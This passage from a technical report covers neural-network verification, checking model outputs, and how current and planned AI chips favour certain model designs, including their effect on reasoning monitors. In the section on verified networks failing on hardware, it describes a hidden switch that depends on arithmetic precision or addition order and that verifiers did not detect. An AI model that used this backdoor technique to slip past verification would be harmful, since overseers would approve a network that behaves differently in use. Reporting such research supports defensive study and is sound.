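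A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The transformers contain more complicated operations, and the task's designers had removed every problem that simple bounds could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but some may be wrong. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had also removed the problems for which they could find one. The competition counted ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as incorrect.

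### Why proofs don't reach large language models

Chips explain little of the size gap between these networks and language models with trillions of parameters. Bounding already runs well on GPUs. If a proof has to consider every combination of undecided neurons, a chip a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more neurons. Memory is also a limit, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies to verification the techniques developers use to train large models across many GPUs.

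Complexity and loose bounds matter much more. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, so they may fail to prove a property that is true. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is one of the largest language models in this literature. For 40 per cent of 50 samples, it certified that the next token would stay the same if the numbers that represent the words changed within a radius of 0.002. That is probably far less than the difference between two words. The certificates aren't strict proofs, because the method doubles an estimate of its own error and relies on tests to show that doubling is enough. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 instead raised the certified share to 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were false.

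Text also can't be changed by a tiny amount, the way a pixel can be slightly brightened. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> ten-token texts, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier treating the model as a black box may have to try every one. A proof therefore needs a structured input set, such as all texts matching a simple pattern. Designers could instead limit how much a change in any layer's input can change its output, but the paper argues that such limits would prevent the sharply focused attention that precise reasoning needs.

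Even with unlimited computing, someone would have to specify what to prove. The competition's chatbot task shows how hard this is. Part of it concerns users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, which a chatbot should answer truthfully. The designers generated variations of each question, turned them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as one of these questions.

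α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, mostly by finding counterexamples. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof leaves out paraphrases that fall outside the box. Neither covers the separate language model that turned the sentences into numbers. Recognising a question is also much simpler than answering it honestly, for which no formal statement exists.

Complexity is the main obstacle to verifying image networks with a few million parameters. For language models, the lack of a specification is probably a more basic obstacle, because even a perfect verifier needs a specification to check the model against.

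### Training and binarising networks for easier proofs

One approach, certified training, keeps the ordinary network but includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds tight. This takes extra computation of a kind that GPUs do well. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained such networks for VNN-COMP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes on which ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy.

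| Network | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Proofs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

For changes of up to 2/255, the wider network was more accurate but harder to verify, even with 1,000 seconds for each picture. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a more hopeful theoretical result, that approximations to a network exist for which interval bounds work well. But the known construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

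In a binarised network, every weight and every neuron's output is either +1 or −1, so a neuron only counts how many inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. The whole network can therefore be written as a logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then search for an input that violates a given property. If no such input exists, the property holds.

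*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a solver that handles such counts directly. Jia and Rinard also trained the networks to have few connections and low thresholds, which simplifies the formula. Their system verified binarised networks hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verifiers handled ordinary networks of the same shape, and it could usually prove robustness for a comparable share of pictures. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) tests another method on handwritten digits and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. It concludes that faster verification might justify slightly worse performance and harder training.

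The competition's traffic-sign networks show that binary weights alone are not enough for formal verification. None of the thirteen tools proved any of the 45 properties, and only three tools disproved any. The test was partly unfair, because the tools were built mainly for ordinary networks and the networks' designers don't mention training for robustness. The networks also weren't all purely binary. The most accurate one used 2,368 ordinary numbers and recognised 96.5 per cent of German signs, while the only fully binary one recognised 81.5 per cent, on smaller pictures.

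GPUs give binarised networks little advantage in training. Developers normally store a full-precision number for each binary weight and adjust it gradually, so training takes about as much computation as training an ordinary network of the same size. Chips with fast low-precision arithmetic could help mainly with running the finished network.

### Logic gate networks

A logic gate network goes further and has no weights after training. Each node is one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as AND or XOR. The connections are usually random and stay fixed. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most ones.

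Ordinary training needs smooth changes, so each gate starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 options, working on numbers between 0 and 1. For example, AND becomes *a* × *b*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Training shifts the weight towards the most useful option, and at the end the program keeps only that one. During training, each gate does 16 calculations instead of one, and its inputs are scattered across memory, so the process is a poor fit for GPUs.

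*LILogic Net* (2025), which also learns the connections, found that a layer of about 2,000 gates took longer to train than one of 4,000 or 8,000, perhaps because the small layer left the GPU underused. The paper also suggests that dense matrix multiplication is faster than selecting a few candidate inputs for each gate, even though selecting them takes less arithmetic.

Once trained, a network of logic gates runs efficiently on existing hardware. An ordinary processor can pack bits from 64 examples into one 64-bit number and apply a gate to all of them with a single instruction. A programmable chip can wire the gates directly. *BitLogic* (2026) trains such networks on GPUs for use on programmable chips, though its speed figures for those chips come from design software, not physical boards.

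In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved properties that hold for all possible inputs, which is much stronger than robustness around one picture. They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data, including loan applications and criminal records. The fairness property required the network to give two people the same label if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender and the network is confident about one of them. To check this, they used a SAT solver to search two copies of the network for a pair of people that broke the rule.

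For two example networks, each query took less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. The team then searched for the lowest confidence at which each network was fair, with a limit of eight hours. The search finished for every dataset except German Credit, where it ran out of time on networks with more than 100 gates per layer. That dataset has only 16 features per person, so a solver can time out at a few hundred gates, even with a design chosen for easy verification. The property is narrower than most people's idea of fairness. Because it compares only people whose other features are identical, a network could pass and still disadvantage women by penalizing occupations held mostly by women.

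Kresse and colleagues describe the networks' accuracy as competitive on these small tables. Earlier logic gate networks learned to recognise digits and small photographs. None of these results gives an operations ratio for language, so it is unclear how well such networks would do if a chip trained them as efficiently as it trains transformers. A better training chip would make larger networks practical, but they would still be difficult to verify.

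### When a verified network fails on the chip

Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but chips round the result of each step. A floating-point number keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so adding 1 to a large enough number changes nothing. The table shows the smallest number at which this happens under the usual rounding rule.

| Number format | Smallest whole number to which adding 1 has no effect |
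|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 32-bit | 16,777,216 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 256 |
| 8-bit (the version with 3 stored fraction bits) | 16 |

The order of a sum therefore matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, but 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 gives 1. GPUs divide long sums among many circuits, and the order can change with the software, the chip or the number of inputs in a batch. Accelerators often reduce the rounding error by adding low-precision products in higher precision, but they don't remove it.

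Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a proof of robustness. They dimmed a picture until the network only just passed a complete verifier's check for robustness around it. They then looked for a permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake, and added tiny random changes to try to make rounding error cause one. This worked in 82 of 320 attempts, and at least once in each of five standard ways of running the network. They deliberately used borderline pictures, so an ordinary picture would usually have more margin.

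Deliberate sabotage is much more worrying. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. One neuron adds numbers whose total depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition, and that total determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. On the same GPU, one such network got 0.11 per cent of the digits right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

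All ten verifier set-ups detected that switch, but none detected the precision-dependent switch or the subtlest order-dependent one, though that order-dependent switch never turned on in the eight environments the team tried. An overseer who relied on a proof could therefore approve a network that behaves quite differently in use.

Szász and colleagues think a proof can cover the real system if the chip always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order and precision exactly. Fixing the order may lose some of the speed that GPUs gain from flexible scheduling. Jia and Rinard warn that a move to lower-precision hardware could invalidate a proof made for another chip. They suggest integer arithmetic, which gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Binarised and logic gate networks have this advantage when they contain no floating-point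 numbers.

### Checking the output instead of the network

A developer can also check a network's output instead of verifying the network itself. A large model proposes a mathematical proof or a program, and a small checker accepts it only if every step follows fixed rules. In Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, the part that has to be trusted is small enough for people to examine closely. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, so the checker can run on an ordinary processor while the model runs on GPUs. Hardware fit is therefore not an obstacle, and the method benefits from every improvement in transformers.

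VNN-COMP shows why checkable evidence matters. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. For 1,161 of them it gave a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. For the other 1,947 it reported only that the property held, so users have to trust code that an AI wrote. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs for such answers.

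The guarantee covers the output, not the model that wrote it, so a model with harmful goals could still write a correct proof. The guarantee also covers only what the specification states. If a sorting program's specification requires the result to be in order but not to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification tools compare a program with its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people wanted.

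Using AI to write the specification doesn't yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when language models translate ordinary instructions into formal ones, the translation usually has valid syntax but often has the wrong meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation could give false assurance. *Spec2Weights* (2026) has a language model write a small network from a specification and then certifies that network against the specification, but this wouldn't catch mistakes in the specification itself.

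Large programs are another difficulty. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) cites a benchmark on which language models that had produced verified code for more than 58 per cent of single functions did so for only 3.69 per cent of tasks where several functions had to work together. Models have quickly become better at writing proofs, so the lower figure probably understates what current ones can do. The paper proposes writing specifications in ordinary language and having a language model check the code against them. This is more flexible but replaces the small trusted checker with another model that can make mistakes.

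*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that provides a proof or similarly strong evidence that the AI will meet the specification. Its supporters point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as critical to safety. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, instead of others having to show that it isn't. They also think AI with such guarantees could remain competitive.

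Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough world model or specification for open-ended tasks. The drone problems in VNN-COMP illustrate the concern on a small scale. α,β-CROWN settled all 80, most of them by proving that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. But the simulated drone is a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of a drone that moves in only two dimensions. If the network mispredicts the effect of a gust of wind, the real drone may crash even though the proof is valid. Modelling how people would react to an AI's advice would be much harder.

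Checking each action separately is easier but guarantees less. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring a system while it runs is the only one of these methods with demonstrated commercial use, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of AI agents that handle transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably make tasks end safely.

Proofs therefore seem most promising for software and for controllers of systems whose physics is well understood. A power company could reasonably demand a proof for the program that opens its valves, but could not yet get one for the advice a chatbot gives its engineers.

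## Planned chips and the designs they would favour

The contests so far used chips already on sale, and the next chips could change some of the results. Chip makers have announced products up to 2028, so they have already settled much of the hardware that the next few generations of models will use. In the table, a step is "measured" if somebody ran it on working hardware, "announced" if it comes from a maker's specifications or plans, and "inferred" if it rests on reasoning or simulation.

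| Chips | What becomes cheap | Designs that gain | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU 8t | Dense arithmetic in 4 and 8 bits (announced) | Transformers and mixtures of experts, plus text diffusion for single users (inferred) | Designs with scattered zeros or branching rules fall further behind (inferred) |
| Groq 3, Cerebras | Fast text generation for one user (measured) | Models that reason at length in text, and looped models (inferred) | The first helps monitoring and the second hurts it (inferred) |
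| Taalas | Running one fixed model (measured) | Whichever model the chip contains (announced) | Checks on the model stay valid for longer, but faults are harder to fix (inferred) |
| Neuromorphic chips | Networks that are mostly inactive (measured on small models) | Recurrent networks (inferred) | No clear gain in readability (inferred) |
| Thermodynamic chips | Random sampling (inferred) | Energy-based models (inferred) | No clear gain in readability or proof (inferred) |

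### Nvidia's Rubin and Google's new TPUs

Nvidia is now bringing its Rubin GPU into full production. The next table compares Nvidia's specifications for Rubin with those for the 2022 H100. Arithmetic speeds are in trillions of operations per second and exclude any speedup from skipping zeros.

| | H100 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit tensor cores | not available | 35,000 | – |
| 8-bit tensor cores | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8× |
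| 16-bit tensor cores | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0× |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 67 | 130 | 1.9× |
| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6× |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7× |

Memory speed grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic but more slowly than 8-bit arithmetic, so how much of the chip sits idle depends on the precision. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in two operations per token, or four operations per byte for each token. Rubin can do about 1,820 operations at 4-bit precision in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it must process about 456 tokens at a time to stay busy. At 16-bit precision it needs only about 208, compared with 295 for the H100.

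Text diffusion uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so Rubin should suit it slightly better than the H100 did, provided the model works in low precision. An ordinary model overtakes a diffusion model at about 23 users on an H100 and about 36 on Rubin, according to a simple calculation. Mixtures of experts should also do well. NVIDIA projects that training one with 10 trillion parameters in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as previous-generation GPUs. The neurons in these models seem somewhat easier to label than those in dense models, so hardware that favours them may bring a small, accidental gain for interpretability.

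Weight-sparse transformers do worse because they rely on the ordinary cores, which are about 1/15 as fast as the tensor cores on the H100 in 16 bits and about 1/270 as fast on Rubin in 4 bits. On Rubin, the ordinary cores would be faster in theory only if fewer than 0.4 per cent of the weights were nonzero. On the H100, Gao and colleagues found that the real threshold was about a sixth of the theoretical one. If that also holds for Rubin, the threshold is about 0.06 per cent, and even a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 would run faster on the tensor cores, although they would multiply all the zeros. This assumes that the sparse model still works in 4 bits, which nobody seems to have tested. In 16 bits, the threshold on Rubin would be about 0.5 per cent, half what it was on the H100. Logic programs also rely on the ordinary cores, so their disadvantage grows too.

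Rubin has mixed implications for proofs. Jia and Rinard recommended integer arithmetic because it gives the same total in any order, but the Rubin specification lists only floating-point formats. A binarised network could avoid this problem, because its products are all +1 or −1 and a true 32-bit floating-point total of such numbers is exact up to about 16.8 million. But Rubin would use 4 bits for each 1-bit weight, so binarised networks would be no more efficient than other 4-bit networks.

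Google has gone further in separating chips for training models from chips for running them. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes one of each. A full installation of the training chip, the TPU 8t, links 9,600 chips with two petabytes of shared memory and performs 121 billion billion operations per second. The TPU 8i, for running models, has 288 GB of main memory and 384 MB on the chip itself, three times as much as its predecessor had on-chip. Both support a 4-bit number format, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips as "coming soon", along with a larger version of the 8i with twice the computing power and on-chip memory.

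StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes the 8t as built for dense matrix multiplication, so a new design still has to train in parallel and use dense matrices. Transformers, looped transformers and parallel recurrences do both. A design that is too expensive to train on the 8t, such as the classical LSTM, gains nothing from fast generation on the 8i.

The split could matter more as reinforcement learning grows. Google Cloud recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as for serving users, because a model spends much of its time generating answers during this training. As more training moves to such chips, designs like the full-bandwidth transformer would be at less of a disadvantage, which would be bad for monitoring. However, the step that updates the weights would still favour parallel designs.

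Nvidia's announced successors mostly continue in the same direction. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists Rubin Ultra for 2027, with a terabyte of memory per package and 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Jon Peddie Research reports in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* that a new architecture called Feynman is due in 2028.

### Fast generation from on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras address the memory problem by keeping a model's weights in the small, fast memory on the chip. Nvidia bought Groq's assets for $20 billion in December 2025. It now sells the Groq 3 chip in racks of 256, according to its developer site. Nvidia says each chip holds only 500 MB but can read it at 150 TB/s. At that speed, the chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, far less time than a GPU needs to read its own.

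| Hardware | Memory for weights | Speed | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| One Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |
| Groq 3 rack (256 chips) | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras CS-3 (one wafer) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms |

The Groq rack works alongside Rubin GPUs. According to a copy of Nvidia's announcement on the forum SemiWiki, the GPUs process the prompt and compute attention, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward and expert layers. Peddie's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured more than 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens. The somewhat smaller Gemma 4 26B reached 303 tokens per second on an H100, though that model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

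An older model, Llama 3.1 8B, allows a wider comparison. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the chip company Taalas, gives the last three speeds below. The Groq figure is for an earlier chip than Groq 3. The H100 figure is the theoretical limit for one user with 16-bit weights.

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 208 | 48 s |
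| Groq | about 600 | 17 s |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 | 5 s |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | 0.6 s |

This speed should help monitoring, because waiting time is one reason to shorten a chain of thought or move it out of the text. Suppose a latent-reasoning model needs half as many steps as a model that writes out all its reasoning. On a 10,000-token problem, the latent model saves about 17 seconds at 300 tokens per second, which most users would notice, but only 1.5 seconds at 3,400. It would still cost about half as much to run, so the argument applies mainly where customers care more about speed than price. An automated monitor should be able to keep up, since it can read finished text in parallel, but a person could not follow the reasoning in real time.

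But looping also suits these chips, because they have very little memory. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB, over 160 times as much as a Groq rack. A trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers fills about eight Groq racks, or some 2,000 chips. If a developer could get the same performance by running half as many layers twice, the model would fit on about four racks. The weights would also still be on the chip for the second pass, unlike on an H100. Nanbeige4.2-3B's looped layers, which take up 4.5 GB, would fit on about ten Groq chips.

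The effect on written reasoning seems likely to be larger at first than the effect on looping, because written reasoning works with existing models and the speed has already been measured. Looping requires a new model, and Groq's chips don't do training, as *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* points out, so developers would still have to train any looped model on hardware that gives looping little advantage. The balance could shift toward looping if looped models with many passes start to work well, since extra passes reuse the same weights and need no extra weight storage.

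The effect of these chips on text diffusion is less clear. The Groq rack can perform only about eight operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so in theory processing four tokens at once uses all of its 8-bit arithmetic capacity. A diffusion model that processes 256 positions to produce 20 tokens would then run at about a third of the speed of an ordinary model, even for one user. But at the measured speed of 3,400 tokens per second, each token takes 0.29 milliseconds, while reading 31 GB of weights should take less than 0.001 milliseconds, so reading weights isn't what limits the rack. The rest of the time probably goes to attention and passing data between chips. A diffusion model would incur some of those delays once per pass instead of once per token, so it could still be faster than an ordinary model. Running DiffusionGemma on a Groq rack would settle this.

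Groq's design could also make proofs more reliable. Its compiler fixes in advance when each chip will compute and communicate, which makes it easier to meet Szász and colleagues' condition that the chip always add numbers in the same order. However, recompiling the model could change the order, and in Nvidia's arrangement attention still runs on GPUs.

### Chips tied to one design

In 2024, the American startup Etched made the most explicit bet on the hardware lottery when it announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Etched wrote that the chip would be useless if another architecture replaced them. It argued that an H100 devotes little of its area to the multiply-and-add operations that transformers depend on. The H100's tensor cores contain about 270,000 circuits for these operations, each with roughly 10,000 transistors, for a total of 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion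 transistors. Etched expected to fit far more of these circuits on Sohu by removing most of what makes a GPU programmable, and it claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s.

A cheap chip of this kind would make it harder to leave the transformer. Etched said a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. If running a transformer on Sohu cost a tenth as much as on a GPU, a more readable design that matched the transformer's cost on a GPU would cost ten times as much as the transformer on Sohu. But the same cost gap would also make it harder to adopt designs with long hidden reasoning. Whether the lock-in is good for safety therefore depends on which alternatives it blocks, and those now closest to commercial use have more hidden reasoning.

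Etched has since dropped the bet. Its July 2026 press release, reprinted as StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation to Scale Production*, calls the hardware "architecture-agnostic" and reports that it runs both Mamba and large mixtures of experts. Kleiner Perkins, an Etched investor, says the original thesis widened as the market evolved. The return of recurrent layers in large models such as Kimi K3 probably contributed to the change.

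This is fairly good evidence against extreme lock-in, because the company with the most to gain from a transformer-only market decided that customers wanted flexibility. An "architecture-agnostic" chip may still not suit models with scattered zeros, though. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes low-voltage arithmetic arrays that stay above 80 per cent of peak speed on mixtures of experts, whose zeros come in large blocks. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted that the company had released no outside benchmarks when it announced more than $1 billion in contracts that summer.

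Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds each chip for a single model. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, who runs the company, explains that it builds the model's weights into the silicon, so the chip never has to fetch them. Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B and cost about $30 million to develop. Taalas had to compress most of the weights to 3 bits, which made the model's answers worse. The next version will use 4 bits and hold about 20 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips.

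AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in August to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), one plan is for customers to try a model on AMD's GPUs and move it to Taalas chips once they are satisfied. A design would then still have to work on GPUs before it reached a Taalas chip. In November, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how AMD would combine the chips with its other products.

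Hard-wiring a model is useful to an overseer because nobody can change the built-in weights on a Taalas chip after manufacture, whereas anyone who has tested or verified a model normally has to trust that the operator is running the same weights. The chip does accept adapters, though, which are small sets of extra weights in rewritable memory that can change a model's behaviour considerably. The overseer also has to test the compressed version of the model, since it differs from the original. If a serious fault appears later and an adapter can't fix it, the owner needs a new chip. And if the chip outputs only tokens, tools that read a model's internal signals could not be used unless the designers provided a way to extract those signals.

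In principle, hard-wired chips could also make weight-sparse transformers practical to run. A chip built for one finished model needs only the connections that model uses, so it avoids the flexible wiring that limits general sparse hardware. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this could save a great deal of chip area. Taalas's present method probably can't achieve this saving, because it changes only two chip layers on top of a standard grid, and a zero presumably takes up as much room as any other weight. A fully custom chip would cost more and wouldn't help with training, where most of the difficulty with sparse models would remain.

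### Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely than GPUs do. Each artificial neuron keeps its state beside its circuits and sends a pulse only when its accumulated input crosses a threshold, so inactive parts of the network use little power. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections spread across 1,152 such chips, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025, has about 2 billion neurons.

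These machines are a long way from training a leading model. One of the more ambitious language experiments, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Intel's chip. Kimi K3 has about 7,500 times as many. In preliminary results, the adapted model ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy, but the team trained it on GPUs.

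The model in that experiment was recurrent and had no attention layers, which fits a chip whose neurons keep their own state. So if neuromorphic hardware succeeded, it would probably favour recurrence, and the classical step-by-step kind, which has the greater opaque serial depth, would no longer be at a disadvantage. Neurons that are seldom active may be easier to label, as MoE-X suggests, but a pulsing network can also carry information in the timing of its pulses, which an overseer would also need to decode. Sparse activity also differs from the sparse connections that made Gao and colleagues' circuits small.

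Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress, which makes them naturally suited to drawing samples from a probability distribution. The startup Normal Computing has built a circuit of eight coupled cells that can invert an 8-by-8 matrix. Another startup, Extropic, estimated in 2025 that chips of its design could match a GPU at generating simple pictures of clothing while using about 10,000 times less energy. That estimate came from simulations and a physical model of the circuit, and the task is many orders of magnitude smaller than training a language model.

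The designs that suit such chips are energy-based models, which give each possible configuration *x* an energy *E*(*x*) and make low energies more likely:

probability of *x* = *e*<sup>−*E*(*x*)</sup> / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of *e*<sup>−*E*</sup> over every configuration. The ratio between two probabilities is easy to calculate because *Z* cancels, but calculating a single probability requires *Z*, and a model with 100 on-off variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> configurations to add up. Probabilistic circuits avoid this problem, so the resemblance between the two approaches is misleading. A thermodynamic chip can sample from a model efficiently, but it doesn't give the exact answers that make a circuit useful for guarantees. Random outputs would also limit a verifier to proving that a mistake is improbable. The energy function of a large model is another big collection of learned numbers,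 and there is no reason to expect people to find it easier to read than a transformer's weights.

### Who decides what chips do well

Model builders influence chip design by requesting features and by designing their own chips. Engineers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made such requests unusually openly in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes training their V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and lists what they would like from future hardware. They had designed the model to suit those GPUs. Because links between servers were much slower than links within a server, they divided 256 experts among eight servers and let each token use experts on at most four of them.

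DeepSeek's main requests concerned low-precision arithmetic, memory and faster communication. For example, it wanted tensor cores to apply a separate scaling factor to each small group of numbers, which makes 8-bit training more accurate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced the year before, could already do something similar. DeepSeek also found that the H800's tensor cores kept only 13 fraction bits when adding up 8-bit products, and asked for more. With 13 fraction bits, a running total of +1s and −1s is exact only up to 16,384, compared with 16.8 million for true 32-bit addition. DeepSeek wanted the extra bits to make training more accurate, but they would also make proofs about binarised networks easier to trust. Such overlaps can occur without anyone caring about safety, though it would be unwise to count on many of them.

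Google's chip designers work with its model builders from the start. Vahdat writes that they sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the keys and values that reasoning models store, and laid out its network for the traffic such models generate. These choices favour attention and long written reasoning.

OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists it with 216 GB of memory at up to 15.4 TB/s and up to 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second. On those figures, it must process about 218 tokens at once to use its full arithmetic capacity, less than half as many as Rubin. OpenAI therefore chose more memory speed relative to arithmetic than Rubin has, which suits token-by-token generation but leaves less idle arithmetic capacity for text diffusion to use.

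Chip makers have most reason to please their largest buyers. Peake reports that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. Anthropic will use up to a million TPUs and already runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to the same report. A laboratory that wanted a few thousand chips for readable models would have very little influence on chip design unless one of these companies asked on its behalf.

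Such a request would also take years to have an effect. Nvidia disclosed Rubin in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, and the chip reached full production only in 2026. Vahdat says Google foresaw the demand behind its new chips several years ago. Since Nvidia has already announced its 2028 generation, a major new feature requested now might not arrive until 2029 or later.

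### AI-written kernels and AI-designed chips

AI might shorten these delays and make unusual designs cheaper, first in software. In early 2025, the best models matched the standard PyTorch software on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks in KernelBench, a test of writing GPU kernels. By 2026, Nvidia's AVO agent was writing kernels that outperformed expert-tuned ones, so an agent could probably take only days to remove much of the software handicap of designs like capsule networks or probabilistic circuits.

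AI help with writing code is weaker on unfamiliar hardware, as KernelShift found, and a truly new chip has almost no existing code for the AI to learn from. Software also can't close the gap between Rubin's ordinary cores and its tensor cores. AI-written code should therefore reduce the part of the hardware lottery that is due to software, and make it easier to see how much is due to the hardware itself.

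Chip design may also be getting faster. Hooker put the development time for a new chip at two to three years. Tom's Hardware reports that Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the help of AI, reached tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months. It is uncertain how much AI contributed to that speed, because Broadcom brought long experience and there was no similar project without AI to compare it with. Taalas developed its first chip for about $30 million with a team of 24, which suggests that a narrow purpose can also lower costs.

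Frostbite, a general-purpose processor, is a purer test. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned, the figure was 3.83, so most of the advantage seems to come from the design rather than the tuning. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, so these are pre-silicon results. A better general-purpose processor would help logic solvers and rule-based programs, which run well on such chips, but a fourfold gain is small next to the exponential growth in computation that limits many of them.

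For weight-sparse transformers, even a cheap custom chip might not save enough to cover its cost. Training a sparse model at the level of GPT-3 would take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak and rented for an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost between $40 million and $420 million. With the present training method, a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead would only halve the time spent on multiplication, so it would save at most $20 million to $210 million per model. Designing it would cost $50 million to $100 million by Etched's estimate, before manufacturing. A developer planning several such models might still save money overall, but a better training method would be worth more than the chip and cost far less to try.
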